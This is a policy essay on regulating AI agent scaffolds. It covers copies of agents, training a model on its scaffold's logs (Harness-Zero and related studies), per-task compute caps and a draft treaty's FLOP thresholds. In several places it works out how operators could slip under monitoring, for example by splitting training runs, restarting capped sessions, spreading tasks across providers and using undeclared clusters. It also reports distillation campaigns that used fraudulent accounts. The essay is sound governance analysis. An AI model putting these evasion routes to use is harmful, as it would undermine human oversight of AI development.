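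More copies don't always save time. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, no number of copies can make it more than ten times faster. Coordination also uses tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured teams building web applications and found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that it rose again, and total use kept growing. A search for a proof may be able to use more copies, because only one approach has to succeed and failed approaches don't harm the others.

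### Whether number counts as a capability

One argument for regulating groups of copies is that speed and number are capabilities in their own right, so a statement about what a model can do is incomplete unless it specifies how many copies are working and how long they have. An attack that would take a century to prepare becomes a threat if a group can prepare it in four days. Similarly, if a group finds and exploits a flaw before the maintainers can repair it, it matters little that a single copy would have found the flaw a year later.

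The reply is that many weak copies can't make a strong system, because adding copies doesn't help if none of them can ever perform a necessary step. Carlini's project offers some support for this. He had tried the same compiler with earlier models, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 also had limits. It never managed to write a small piece of code needed to start Linux on some processors, and new features kept breaking old ones.

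Results from mixed teams support the same conclusion. Kim, Gu and colleagues combined strong and weak models on the web-browsing tasks. Their centralised mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 points below teams using only the strong model. Debating mixed teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members. A team with a weak Anthropic coordinator and strong subagents was an exception, scoring 42% against 32% for an all-strong team.

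The reply is correct about steps that are impossible for the model. But a regulator would have to know which steps those are, and a test can't distinguish a zero chance of success from a very small one without a great many attempts. A large task may also contain no impossible step, only more steps than one copy can complete in time or keep in its context window. A group of copies can still do such a task, even though each copy is too weak to do it alone. The reply therefore gives good reason to doubt that groups of small models will match frontier models in general, but it doesn't show that a particular permitted model is safe regardless of how many copies are run.

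### Testing and licensing a group

Ordinary tests can miss what a group of copies could do. If a model succeeds at a forbidden task 2% of the time, a test of ten attempts has an 82% chance of showing no successes. An operator with 1,000 copies and a good checker will almost certainly find a success.

The tester could make more attempts, but the number needed quickly becomes large. Suppose a regulator wants 1,000 copies to have less than a 5% chance of producing even one success. Each attempt must then have less than about a 1 in 19,500 chance of succeeding. To establish that with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 58,000 attempts without a single success, or 58 times as many as the group would make. This might be affordable for a short hacking exercise that a program can score, but not for a project like the compiler, where one attempt costs $20,000. The tester would also have to try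 different ways of dividing the work, since the Google study found that the best design varied by task.

A law could instead license a particular model in a particular scaffold, with a maximum number of copies. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing several agents together, because tests of one model in isolation don't reveal collusion or failures of coordination. They also think that a company whose system is much more capable than its base model should take some responsibility for the risk, but they acknowledge that these companies are hard to identify among the many businesses that build on AI models.

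For a group of copies like Carlini's, it is clear who is responsible, because one person wrote the loop and started the copies. A rule could hold that operator responsible for the combined result even if no single copy did anything forbidden. Assigning responsibility is harder when an operator divides a project among several providers and each sees only a harmless part. Goemans and colleagues suggest giving agents unique IDs, restricting their access and setting protocols for how they communicate. These measures would help trace agents whose operators cooperate, but an operator running open weights on private machines could leave out the IDs.

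Some groups have no organiser. Goemans and colleagues use the term diffusion effects for the combined results of many AI systems being widely used and interacting. They argue that these can add up to a "collective capability" that no test of a model would predict. One of their two examples is monoculture, where a few models become so dominant that a subtle flaw in one turns up everywhere. This is the problem of shared blind spots across a whole economy. The other is a cascade, such as agents in a financial market reacting to each other until a small disturbance becomes a large one.

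A red line fits both examples poorly because they are unintended failures, not abilities. There is also nobody to apply for a licence, because the bank that runs one of the agents doesn't control the rest. Rules for particular industries and better preparation for failures seem more suitable, and Goemans and colleagues rely partly on these. They add that such effects are hard to measure today, let alone forecast.

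Even where there is an organiser, a limit on the number of copies would be awkward to enforce. The operator can change the number in seconds. It also has no clear physical meaning, since one set of weights in a chip's memory can serve many conversations at once. Carlini's project had 16 agents at a time but nearly 2,000 sessions, each starting with an empty context window, and lawmakers would have to specify which of these numbers they meant. An operator could also obey a limit of one copy and run it a thousand times in a row, which would be slower but keep the full benefit of independent attempts. To limit both simultaneous and successive runs, a rule would have to count the total computation used for a task.

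## Training a model on the work of its own scaffold

Any scaffold that keeps logs also produces training data. Suppose a model fails a set of coding tasks alone but solves some of them with a test suite, retries and a search tool. Its owner keeps only the trajectories that passed the tests and trains the model to produce the same steps. If the training works, the model can solve many of those tasks with a plainer scaffold. The owner can then put a good scaffold around the new model and repeat the process on harder tasks. Training a model on the outputs of another model or system is called distillation, and here the teacher is the same model with more software around it.

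A scaffold can produce useful training data even if it rarely succeeds. With a good checker and enough attempts, a 2% success rate can yield a success on most tasks, and the owner can train on each one. Kim and colleagues point out that even rare successes on tasks previously out of reach can be a foundation for further learning. The seven criminal cases that only their optimised scaffold solved hardly affect a benchmark score, but they are examples that the original system had not produced.

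### Earlier versions of the loop

The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search program used the network to explore many continuations, and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. DeepMind trained the network to predict the move the search would choose, then ran the search again with the improved network. AlphaGo Zero began with random play and was trained without human games.

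By the end of training, the network's Elo rating, which measures playing strength, was 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with the search. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 using a search of its own, was rated 3,144. Training had therefore moved a great deal of ability into the weights, although the search still added a lot.

Anthony, Tian and Barber called the same idea expert iteration in 2017 and applied it to the board game Hex. The slow search is the expert, and the network is an apprentice that learns to imitate it. The improved network then makes the next round of search stronger.

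Paul Christiano's iterated amplification replaces the search with a person, who splits a hard question into parts, gives these to copies of a model and combines the answers. Training teaches the model to give the combined answer directly, and the person then repeats the process with copies of the improved model. Christiano wanted a safe way to train models on tasks whose results people can't judge directly. In 2018 he, Shlegeris and Amodei tried it on small algorithmic problems, with a program in place of the person.

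*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) lists work from 2022 onwards in which language models trained on their own filtered output. Most of the tasks in that work are harder to check than Go, where the rules determine who won every game. An agent's owner often has only a partial check, such as a test suite that misses some bugs.

### Harness-Zero

The most direct test with a complete agent scaffold comes from Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion weights, on three kinds of task. One was editing real spreadsheets, from a benchmark called SpreadsheetBench Verified, and another was the AppWorld chores. In the chemistry task, USPTO Retrosynthesis, the model has to name the ingredients from which a chemist could make a given molecule in one step. The method works like this:

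1. Build a specialised scaffold for each kind of task. A coding agent running Kimi K3 studied failed runs and revised the tools, checks, instructions and notes over three rounds. It could add only fixes that would help with a whole class of tasks.
2. Rewrite each scaffold as guidance for a reviewer, in this case the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.
3. Let Qwen attempt the training tasks in a bare scaffold, whose one tool runs shell commands. The reviewer reads each step before the scaffold carries it out, and either passes it or replaces it. It doesn't see the answers.
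4. Train Qwen on the resulting trajectories, 1,269 in all, going through them twice.
5. Test Qwen on new tasks in the bare scaffold, with no reviewer.

The reviewer is needed because a scaffold does some of its work outside the model. Many spreadsheet tasks, for instance, come with a few cells filled in as examples, which agents often overwrote. The specialised scaffold compared the edited file with the original and blocked the model from finishing if an example had changed. Training on a record of that block doesn't teach the model to make the comparison itself. So when Qwen tried to finish without checking, the reviewer substituted a command that compared the files, written as if it were Qwen's own. After training, Qwen protected the example cells in 24 of the 26 test tasks where it had previously done so only with the specialised scaffold. Across 28 such habits, the average recovery rate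 was 82.3%.

The table gives success rates on the new tasks. AppWorld tasks come in groups of three, and a group counts as a success only if the model completes all three.

| Model and scaffold | Spreadsheets | AppWorld | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, bare scaffold | 31.0% | 26.8% | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Original model, specialised scaffold | 39.0% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
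| Separate model trained for each task, bare scaffold | 44.0% | 58.9% | 30.0% | 44.3% |
| One model trained on all three, bare scaffold | 47.0% | 39.3% | 21.0% | 35.8% |

On average, the separately trained models did slightly better without the specialised scaffolds than the original did with them. That difference could easily be chance, because the tests had only 100 spreadsheets, 56 groups of chores and 100 reactions. The rise from 23.3% to 44.3% is far too large to be chance. The trained models also used 27% to 86% fewer tokens per task than the original with its specialised scaffold, because their input no longer included long instructions and tool descriptions.

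Chemistry was the exception, as training recovered only part of the specialised scaffold's benefit there. That scaffold supplied software for proposing and checking molecules, as well as knowledge about reactions. Ye and colleagues conclude that procedures are easier to train into a model than deep knowledge of a field.

The simplest version of the loop did badly on the same task. When the researchers trained Qwen on its own runs with the specialised scaffold, it stayed at 12%, though they kept the failed runs as well as the successful ones. Training Qwen on GPT-5.6 Sol's own runs did no better. Training it on GPT-5.6 Sol's runs with the specialised scaffold lowered it to 3%, because Qwen learned to call tools that the bare scaffold didn't have. Showing the reviewer the correct answers made 98.6% of the training runs succeed, but Qwen still reached only 15%.

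For ordinary self-training, the researchers let Qwen make twice as many attempts in the bare scaffold, then trained it on the successful ones. This raised its AppWorld score from 26.8% to 50.0%, about as high as the specialised scaffold had raised it, but did not improve its spreadsheet score and added two points in chemistry.

Harness-Zero's chemistry result can fairly be described as mostly copying a stronger model, since GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 94% of the tokens in those trajectories. But it wrote only 13% of the AppWorld tokens, and AppWorld had the largest gain. A strong enough model might also be able to review itself. In a separate test without training, Ye and colleagues had the same model do the task and review its own work. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 31% to 60% in chemistry, slightly above its 56% with the specialised scaffold. The weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached 36%, well below its 48%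 with the specialised scaffold. Nobody has shown that training on DeepSeek's self-corrected runs would work, but the runs would be easy to produce.

### What survives without the scaffold

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) calls this transfer internalization. The test is to remove the scaffold's help and see whether the model still chooses the right action. The survey also covers MAGDi, which trains one small model on recorded discussions among several models. The small model can then keep some of the gain from those discussions without repeating them.

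The results depend heavily on what the training text includes. *SkillCore* (2026) trained models on trajectories from agents that could look up written procedures, called skills, both with and without the text about skills. A Qwen3-8B trained without that text almost stopped asking for skills (2.6% of the time), and judges preferred its work to the original model's in 82.8% of comparisons. A Qwen3-8B trained with the text asked for skills 44.5% of the time, even though none were available, and its work was preferred in only 58.9% of comparisons. It had learned to depend on the scaffold, much like the Qwen model that kept calling missing chemistry tools.

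Other researchers give the model help during reinforcement learning and remove it later. *SkillScaffold* (2026) supplied skills mainly on tasks that the model failed alone. On training tasks where skills had helped early on, the success rate without them later rose by 16.6 to 65.0 points across four benchmarks. Because the model had practised these tasks, some of the rise might have come from practice rather than from the skills. *PATS* (2026) compared training with and without skills for a model with 1.5 billion weights. When both versions were tested without skills, the one trained with them assigned a higher probability to 24 successful trajectories. This is weaker evidence than completed tasks, but the comparison isolates the effect of the skills.

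*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* provides the main evidence against easy transfer. Its experiments put search programs around very small models, then trained copies of each model on up to 20,000 records of the search, in several formats. A copy of the same size never matched the original model with its search. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.6% with a scaffold that made 85 calls per problem, while a trained copy answering in one pass levelled off near 36%. A larger trained model, with 4 billion weights, closed the gap.

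The limit that the paper proves for brief reasoning may explain this, because training on records of a search doesn't remove it. A simpler scaffold was easier for a model to learn, and a copy of the same size could match it on familiar kinds of problem. Harness-Zero largely avoids the limit because its trained model still works in a loop, with a shell and many calls per task. A habit such as checking a file before finishing fits easily into that loop. A scaffold that gets its results from a large search would be harder to do without.

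### Repeating the loop

The evidence for one round of training is much stronger than the evidence for ten. *ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran three rounds on simulated household chores and crafting puzzles. In each round, the teacher was the model with notes drawn from its own earlier trajectories, though such notes are less than a full scaffold. The student was the same model without the notes, and it became the teacher in the next round.

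OEL, one of two existing methods tested, raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on unfamiliar chores from 57.0% to 66.7% in the first round. The rate then fell to 61.7% and later to 41.4%, well below the starting rate. Across six combinations of model and test, OEL always ended below its first-round score, and the other method, SDPO, did so in five of the six.

Training the student to act without notes had apparently made the model worse at using them, so the teachers deteriorated. Jin and colleagues added a training term that preserved the model's behaviour with notes, and concentrated on the steps where notes changed its choices most. With these changes, OEL reached 70.8%, 73.4% and 78.4% on the same chores. Neither method's average fell from one round to the next in any of the six settings, though three rounds is a short test.

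Collapse can also happen when the checker is a program. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained two Qwen models on programming problems, with a grader marking solutions as passed or failed. Over ten successive campaigns of 20 training steps, the success rate rose quickly and then fell, sometimes almost to zero.

Collapse limits how much a model can gain from repeated rounds, but that should give a regulator little comfort. The owner can save the weights after each round and return to the best version. On the household chores, both of the methods that later declined had beaten the untrained model after one round.

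A second round helped in one case, an image generator. In *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026), researchers trained the generator on the improved prompts that its scaffold had written. With a plain scaffold, the trained generator scored half a point higher than the original had with its full scaffold. The researchers then renewed the scaffold's skills for the trained generator, and its average score rose again.

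### Copying from other companies

Competitors evidently think trajectories are worth having. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude models, mainly targeting agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had also harvested outputs from OpenAI's models.

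These campaigns are evidence of demand, but not of how much the copying models gained. Anthropic gives no measurement, and it has an interest because it sells the models and cites the campaigns in support of export controls on chips. Harness-Zero gives some reason to doubt that the gains were large, since training on GPT-5.6 Sol's unassisted runs lowered the small Qwen model's spreadsheet score from 31% to 20%. But that experiment used 487 trajectories, and millions of exchanges might teach a larger model much more.

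### What a round costs, and what the draft treaty counts

The cost of a round follows from the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so the calculation counts only these active weights. For a model with 100 billion active weights and a billion tokens of trajectories, the cost is

6 × (100 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

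A billion tokens would be 20,000 trajectories of 50,000 tokens each. The training computation would take less than eleven hours at the speed Scher and colleagues assume for sixteen H100s. The draft treaty's monitoring limit of 10^22 FLOP is about 17 times the compute this training would use.

Harness-Zero was far smaller. Even if all 1,269 trajectories had reached the maximum of 65,536 tokens, training would have taken about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the monitoring limit. The copying campaigns might also have stayed under the limit. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, training the 100-billion-weight model on them once would take 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

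Producing the trajectories can take more computation than training on them. Running a model takes about two operations per active weight per token. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the owner must generate ten billion tokens to keep one billion, which takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The draft counts computation that optimises the weights, so generating the attempts is probably exempt. An inspector could object that it is part of training, as it is in reinforcement learning, but the total would still be only 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

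Memory might be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Training every weight of a large model takes several times as much memory as running it. The five programmers with DeepSeek-R1 and a dozen H100s would probably have to train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged, as Ye and colleagues did.

Under the draft, even such a small job is a training run, because Article II's definition includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and iterative self-play. But each run stays below the monitoring limit, and none of the fifteen articles requires adding up successive runs on one model. Seventeen rounds at 6 × 10^20 would total more than 10^22, and 167 would total more than 10^23, the limit for post-training, but no one would have to report any of them.

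A prosecutor could argue that a script that alternates between attempts and training for a month is one process, since the definition covers "any computational process" that optimises a model's parameters. The argument is weaker against a company that serves customers for a month, trains on the logs over a weekend, and then repeats the cycle. Article VIII also restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", which might apply to somebody who invents a way of splitting up a large run. But companies have ordinary reasons to fine-tune on their agents' work, and using a published method takes no new research. Harness-Zero, for example, already has a public code repository.

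Scher and colleagues warn more generally that an innovation which made much better use of fine-tuning or inference would be a major risk to the agreement and could arrive with little warning. Negotiators could respond by counting all training on a model and its descendants towards one total. Inspectors could apply that rule in declared facilities, but many of these runs would fit on clusters too small to declare.

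Each separate act is therefore clearly either scaffolding or training, but the distinction is much less useful for the sequence as a whole. Building and running a scaffold, which is exempt, produces training data in the logs that companies already save to find bugs. A small fine-tuning run on that data makes the scaffold's gain permanent, and anyone who copies the new weights gets that gain without needing the specialised scaffold.

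A gain from training should be easier for inspectors to detect than a gain from a private scaffold, because it should show up in tests of the new weights. But the draft provides for tests only of models from declared training, which leaves out runs this small.

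## Capping the computation spent on a task

Retries, teams of copies and the production of training data all use inference, so a regulator who cannot judge a scaffold's code could instead limit how much computation anyone may use on one task. The argument for such a cap is that scaffolds get most of their gains by calling the model more often. A model that rarely succeeds at a task needs many attempts, however good the scaffold's code is, so an inspector would only need to measure the computation used.

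A cap would also help safety testers, who currently have to guess how much computation an operator might use on a task. If the law allowed at most 30 million tokens per task, they could stop testing at that amount.

However, some improvements need no extra computation, so a cap would not prevent them. In the *Blow Out* example, both scaffolds searched twice, and the improved one did better because it searched for the right thing.

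### What a budget buys

At about 2 FLOP per active weight per token, a model with 100 billion active weights uses

2 × (100 × 10^9) = 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

The draft treaty's monitoring of training starts at 10^22 FLOP, which is enough to produce 50 billion tokens at that rate. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that an owner can leave undeclared, have a combined rated speed of about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At 30% of that speed, they could produce about 2 billion tokens a day and reach 50 billion in about 24 days.

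MIRI effectively assumes full speed when it estimates that such a cluster would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Text generation often runs below even 30% of rated speed, because the chips have to read the weights from memory for each new token. Operators can use each read for many conversations at once, but a small private cluster may have few conversations. At 5% of rated speed, the 50 billion tokens would take almost five months. An index that Epoch AI published in November 2026 therefore compares chips for inference by memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP per second.

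The table applies the 30% figure to budgets from real tests and projects, as though a model with 100 billion active weights had done the work. The first three budgets come from *More compute, more capability*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). MirrorCode is an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch.

| Work | Tokens | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
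| AISI's earlier limit for one hacking exercise | 2.5 million | 5 × 10^17 | under 2 minutes |
| Smallest budget that let any model complete AISI's 32-step network attack | 30 million | 6 × 10^18 | 21 minutes |
| A very long run on MirrorCode | 1 billion | 2 × 10^20 | 12 hours |
| Carlini's compiler | 2.1 billion | 4 × 10^20 | 25 hours |
| The draft treaty's monitoring level | 50 billion | 10^22 | 24 days |

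A single run would take longer than this, because each token depends on the ones before it and the cluster reaches these speeds only by working on many runs at once. Even so, a cap of 10^22 FLOP per task would be nearly useless, since it would allow more than 1,600 attempts at the network attack. Ruling out even one attempt of that length would require a cap less than a thousandth as high.

### How success grows with the budget

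In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular tested how much more models achieve on hacking tasks when they can run for longer. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. At AISI, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models from November 2025 kept improving at large budgets, while older ones gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

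On a curve like this, a cap has to be very low to make much difference. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every doubling of the tokens adds the same amount, each adds about 5.4 percentage points. Halving the cap from 50 million tokens would then lower the success rate only from 30% to about 25%, and lowering it to 5% would require cutting the cap by 96%.

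METR (2026), the evaluation organisation formerly called ARC Evals, cites a more extreme case. AlphaCode, an early DeepMind programming system, solved almost no problems at the first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. Cutting the number of attempts from a million to 1,000 would only have about halved its success rate.

The effect can also be described by the length of task a model can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. AISI uses a stricter threshold of 80% and estimates that the frontier horizon for hacking tasks is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. But the strongest models did far better than this trend even on the smaller budget. In May 2026 AISI reported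 that, with only 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on its longest tasks, which take people up to 12 hours.

A regulator might want to convert a forbidden task length directly into a number of tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. But AISI also reports that token use grows no faster than in proportion to human time, which is hard to reconcile with the rule. If a one-minute task uses 5,000 tokens, proportional growth gives only 12 million for a 40-hour week, rather than billions. AISI fitted the relationship to the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, which may explain some of the difference. A cap based on the rule of thumb could therefore be far too high.

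### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the point where extra tokens stop helping. They used one simple scaffold on five benchmarks and let models submit answers repeatedly, sometimes telling them whether an answer was right. They also reused AISI's hacking data.

On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million added 0.3 points. On the bug reports of SWE-bench Pro, nearly doubling a budget of 16 million tokens also added 0.3 points. The gain was much larger on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, where an increase from 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 points, though the researchers used only 12 problems.

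McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if, at the rate of gain they saw near the token limit, a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one point. By this standard, none of the ten models had levelled off on AISI's shorter hacking exercises at 50 million tokens, and none of the six had done so on command-line tasks at 10 million. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. This is a problem for regulators because agents can readily check their work when hacking.

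METR has generally assumed in its measurements that success levels off as token limits rise, and Kwa and colleagues set their limits high enough to reach that plateau. AISI also thinks METR's results show that the continued gains in hacking may not extend to all software engineering. But the plateau also depends on the scaffold. In February 2026 METR limited Claude Opus 4.5 to 8 million tokens and GPT-5 to 16 million, and acknowledged that these limits might be too low for Claude Code and Codex, which may use more tokens than METR's own scaffolds.

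These curves probably understate what people would achieve under a legal cap. METR points out that an agent may work differently if it knows its budget. If everybody had to stay within 10 million tokens, developers would design scaffolds for that limit and could use automated search to look for the one that solved the most tasks within it.

### Trading training for inference

The draft treaty limits training, so it matters how much inference can make up for a smaller training run. In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024), Erdil concluded that AI companies should spend comparable amounts of computing power on training and inference, provided they can exchange one for the other without losing performance.

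Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, applied the same exchange to legal thresholds. Drawing on earlier work at Epoch AI, he estimated that ten times as much inference is worth 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. If R is the factor by which inference increases and G the equivalent increase in training, this gives

G = R^s, with s between about 0.48 and 1.

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, which corresponds to s = 0.75. He warns that performance often stops improving after inference has grown by a few factors of ten, and that getting further takes substantial research and engineering. But companies were already doing that work. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

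*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that most individual techniques can shift computation between training and inference by a factor of at most 10 to 100, beyond which more inference can't replace a larger training run. A scaffold can combine several techniques, so its limit might be higher, but nobody seems to have measured the combined range.

The newest estimate comes from Ruiloba Portilla, who compared models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. He reports that cutting training by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference. However, his token counts for the two groups of models are 1.6 million and 111,300, a ratio of only 14. The tradeoff between training and inference also varied by task. GPT-OSS-120B gained about five times as much per extra token as the 20B version on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained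 more on a test of customer service agents.

Under Ord's range, a regulator who wanted to keep the gain below that of a threefold increase in training would have to cap a task's computation at 3 to 10 times the ordinary budget. That is a tight limit, and much smaller increases can matter when two models are close in capability. Goemans and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

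Developers could also train models to suit the cap. A training run of 10^24 FLOP can produce a model with 100 billion weights trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, or one with 10 billion weights trained on 17 trillion. Under an inference cap of 6 × 10^18 FLOP, the larger model can use 30 million tokens per task and the smaller one 300 million. The smaller model would usually do worse on each attempt but could make ten times as many. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that when developers plan for repeated attempts, the best model for a given training budget is much smaller, and trained for much longer, than under the usual rules. A cap on tokens instead of FLOP would remove the smaller model's advantage, but it would count every token equally, regardless of the model's size.

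### What counts as one task

A program can easily count the tokens in one session, but a task can span many sessions. Carlini's copies used about 2.1 billion tokens in nearly 2,000 sessions, an average of roughly a million per session. A cap of 2 million tokens per session might hardly have affected the compiler.

Longer runs would be easy to break up in the same way. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, the scaffold replaced earlier turns with a summary whenever the conversation exceeded 130,000 tokens, so a run of many millions of tokens already consisted of shorter stretches joined by summaries. Under a cap, a user could save the latest summary in a file, close the session and start another from the file. To prevent this, a law would have to ban carrying memory from one session to the next, which would also ban the notes that Claude Code keeps about a project.

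Even without memory, a user with a good checker can start again. In AISI's illustration, one run of 50 million tokens succeeds 30% of the time. The same tokens would cover 25 runs of 2 million, each with a 5% chance of success. If every task is equally hard and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72%. But if the 5% means that short runs always solve one task in twenty and never solve the rest, restarting adds nothing.

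McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On command-line tasks, the short runs solved more once each had between 500,000 and a million tokens. On SWE-bench Pro, they needed 2.3 to 3 million each. A per-run cap would have to be below these thresholds to stop people from making up the loss by restarting. But published tests of coding agents already allow up to about 7 million tokens per run on the command-line benchmark and 16 million on SWE-bench Pro, so such a cap would interrupt a lot of ordinary programming.

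A cap on the whole task would cover all the sessions, but someone would have to decide where the task begins and ends. Finding a flaw, writing an exploit and getting through a network could count as three tasks or one. If an attacker buys each part from a different provider, no provider sees the total computation.

A cap on computation per task also effectively limits how large a task can be. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a larger task needs more tokens even if the agent works just as efficiently, in the same way that a person would have to be paid more to do it. A regulator could allow for this by setting the cap as a share of what human workers would cost. That would restrict brute force on small tasks, but it would give the largest budgets to the largest attacks, and officials would have to estimate how long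 each task would take a person.

Limits per user avoid having to define a task. But a company with a thousand programmers needs far more computation than a student, and an attacker may need only a few successes. Ord notes that somebody who cares about a small number of tasks can spend 100,000 times the usual amount of computation on each. A monthly quota large enough for a small business could allow a very long attack on one target. People can also open more accounts to get around a limit. The Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account.

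### Cheaper tokens and thriftier scaffolds

Price already discourages very long runs, but the effect weakens each year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens for the whole benchmark in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. The later model's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell to roughly a third. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while Ruiloba Portilla calculates a median factor of 73 a year for running one collection of benchmarks. The rate is very uncertain, since his estimate drops to 27 with a different weighting and one group of models left out.

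A cap in dollars would loosen as fast as the cost of a task falls, whatever the true rate is. Cheaper chips would not loosen a cap in FLOP, but a drop in the computation agents need per task would. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year while total computing capacity grew 2.6 times, which implies that each unit of computing power supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

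A ban on large training runs would slow some of this progress, since part of it comes from new models. But small amounts of training on a scaffold's own records could continue. In *Harness-Zero*, such training reduced token use enough that, in the best case, the same cap would allow about seven times as much work.

Scaffolds also differ in efficiency from the start. OpenCode and Goose, for example, differ 40-fold in tokens per solved task. If the regulator sets the cap high enough for users of an inefficient scaffold to finish their work, users of an efficient one can do many times as much. Lowering the cap to suit the efficient scaffold would force everyone else to switch.

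### Legitimate work that a cap would stop

Judging by HealthBench, a cap of a million tokens would rarely affect answers to medical questions. It would hinder software work more, because AISI found that raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on programming benchmarks by about 25%. A cap low enough to prevent the 30-million-token network attack would also have ruled out Carlini's compiler, and probably long searches for mathematical proofs. Defenders who look for flaws in their own software need the same long runs as attackers. Safety testers would need an exemption to find out what somebody who broke the cap might achieve.

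A regulator could set the cap where long runs stop being worthwhile for businesses. METR has proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which human workers become more cost-effective than agents. Above it, a company would lose little by hiring people instead. METR tried the idea on a contest to train a small language model faster, where each further 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. AISI's long hacking runs cost less than $60 each, so a cap set at the expenditure horizon would probably be far too high to stop them.

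### Who could meter it

Companies that sell access to a model already count tokens to charge for them, so they could cut off an account at its limit. Companies that only rent out chips, and inspectors at a declared facility, could use the number of chips and their running time to calculate the most tokens the chips might have produced. But they would need the operator's logs to divide the total among tasks.

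The law would also have to define what counts. Scaffolds often resend the whole conversation with every call, but providers can save computation by storing their work on the part they have already processed. When they do, counting every token sent overstates the computation. McFadyen and colleagues left out the tokens used by the models that graded answers, and a legal cap with that exception would not limit how many checkers a scaffold used. Test suites and search programs run on ordinary processors and use no model tokens, so developers could stay under a token cap by moving more of the work into them.

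Inference is also easier to spread across many sites than training. Ord expects this to weaken data-centre monitoring, know-your-customer rules for cloud companies, and export controls on chips. On a private cluster, the only token counter may be in the operator's own scaffold, which the operator can edit. Governments could still limit the number of chips anyone may own without inspection, which would cap the total computation. But at 2 billion tokens a day, the sixteen H100s that the draft treaty leaves undeclared could run more than 60 attempts a day at AISI's network attack.

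## Hosted models and released weights

The tokens used on a task are easiest to count when every request passes through one company's servers, as with Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models. The customer's scaffold sends text to the company, which runs the model on its own chips and sends text back without releasing the weights. Customers can also run an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1, themselves. The scaffold may be identical in both cases, but a company can monitor the work and stop it only if it hosts the model.

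### What a host sees

On every call, the host receives the instructions, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier tool requests. It also has the model's output, including the next tool request, and knows how many tokens each account uses and how quickly.

An analyst could infer a lot about a scaffold from these records, but the host can't see the code on the customer's machine. If a scaffold requests 100 versions of a program, tests them locally and keeps one, the host sees 100 similar requests and may never learn which version worked. The scaffold may also use one company's model for planning and another's for writing code, so that each host sees only part of the work. The purpose of the work is even harder to determine, because the owner of a web server and somebody trying to break into it may request the same test.

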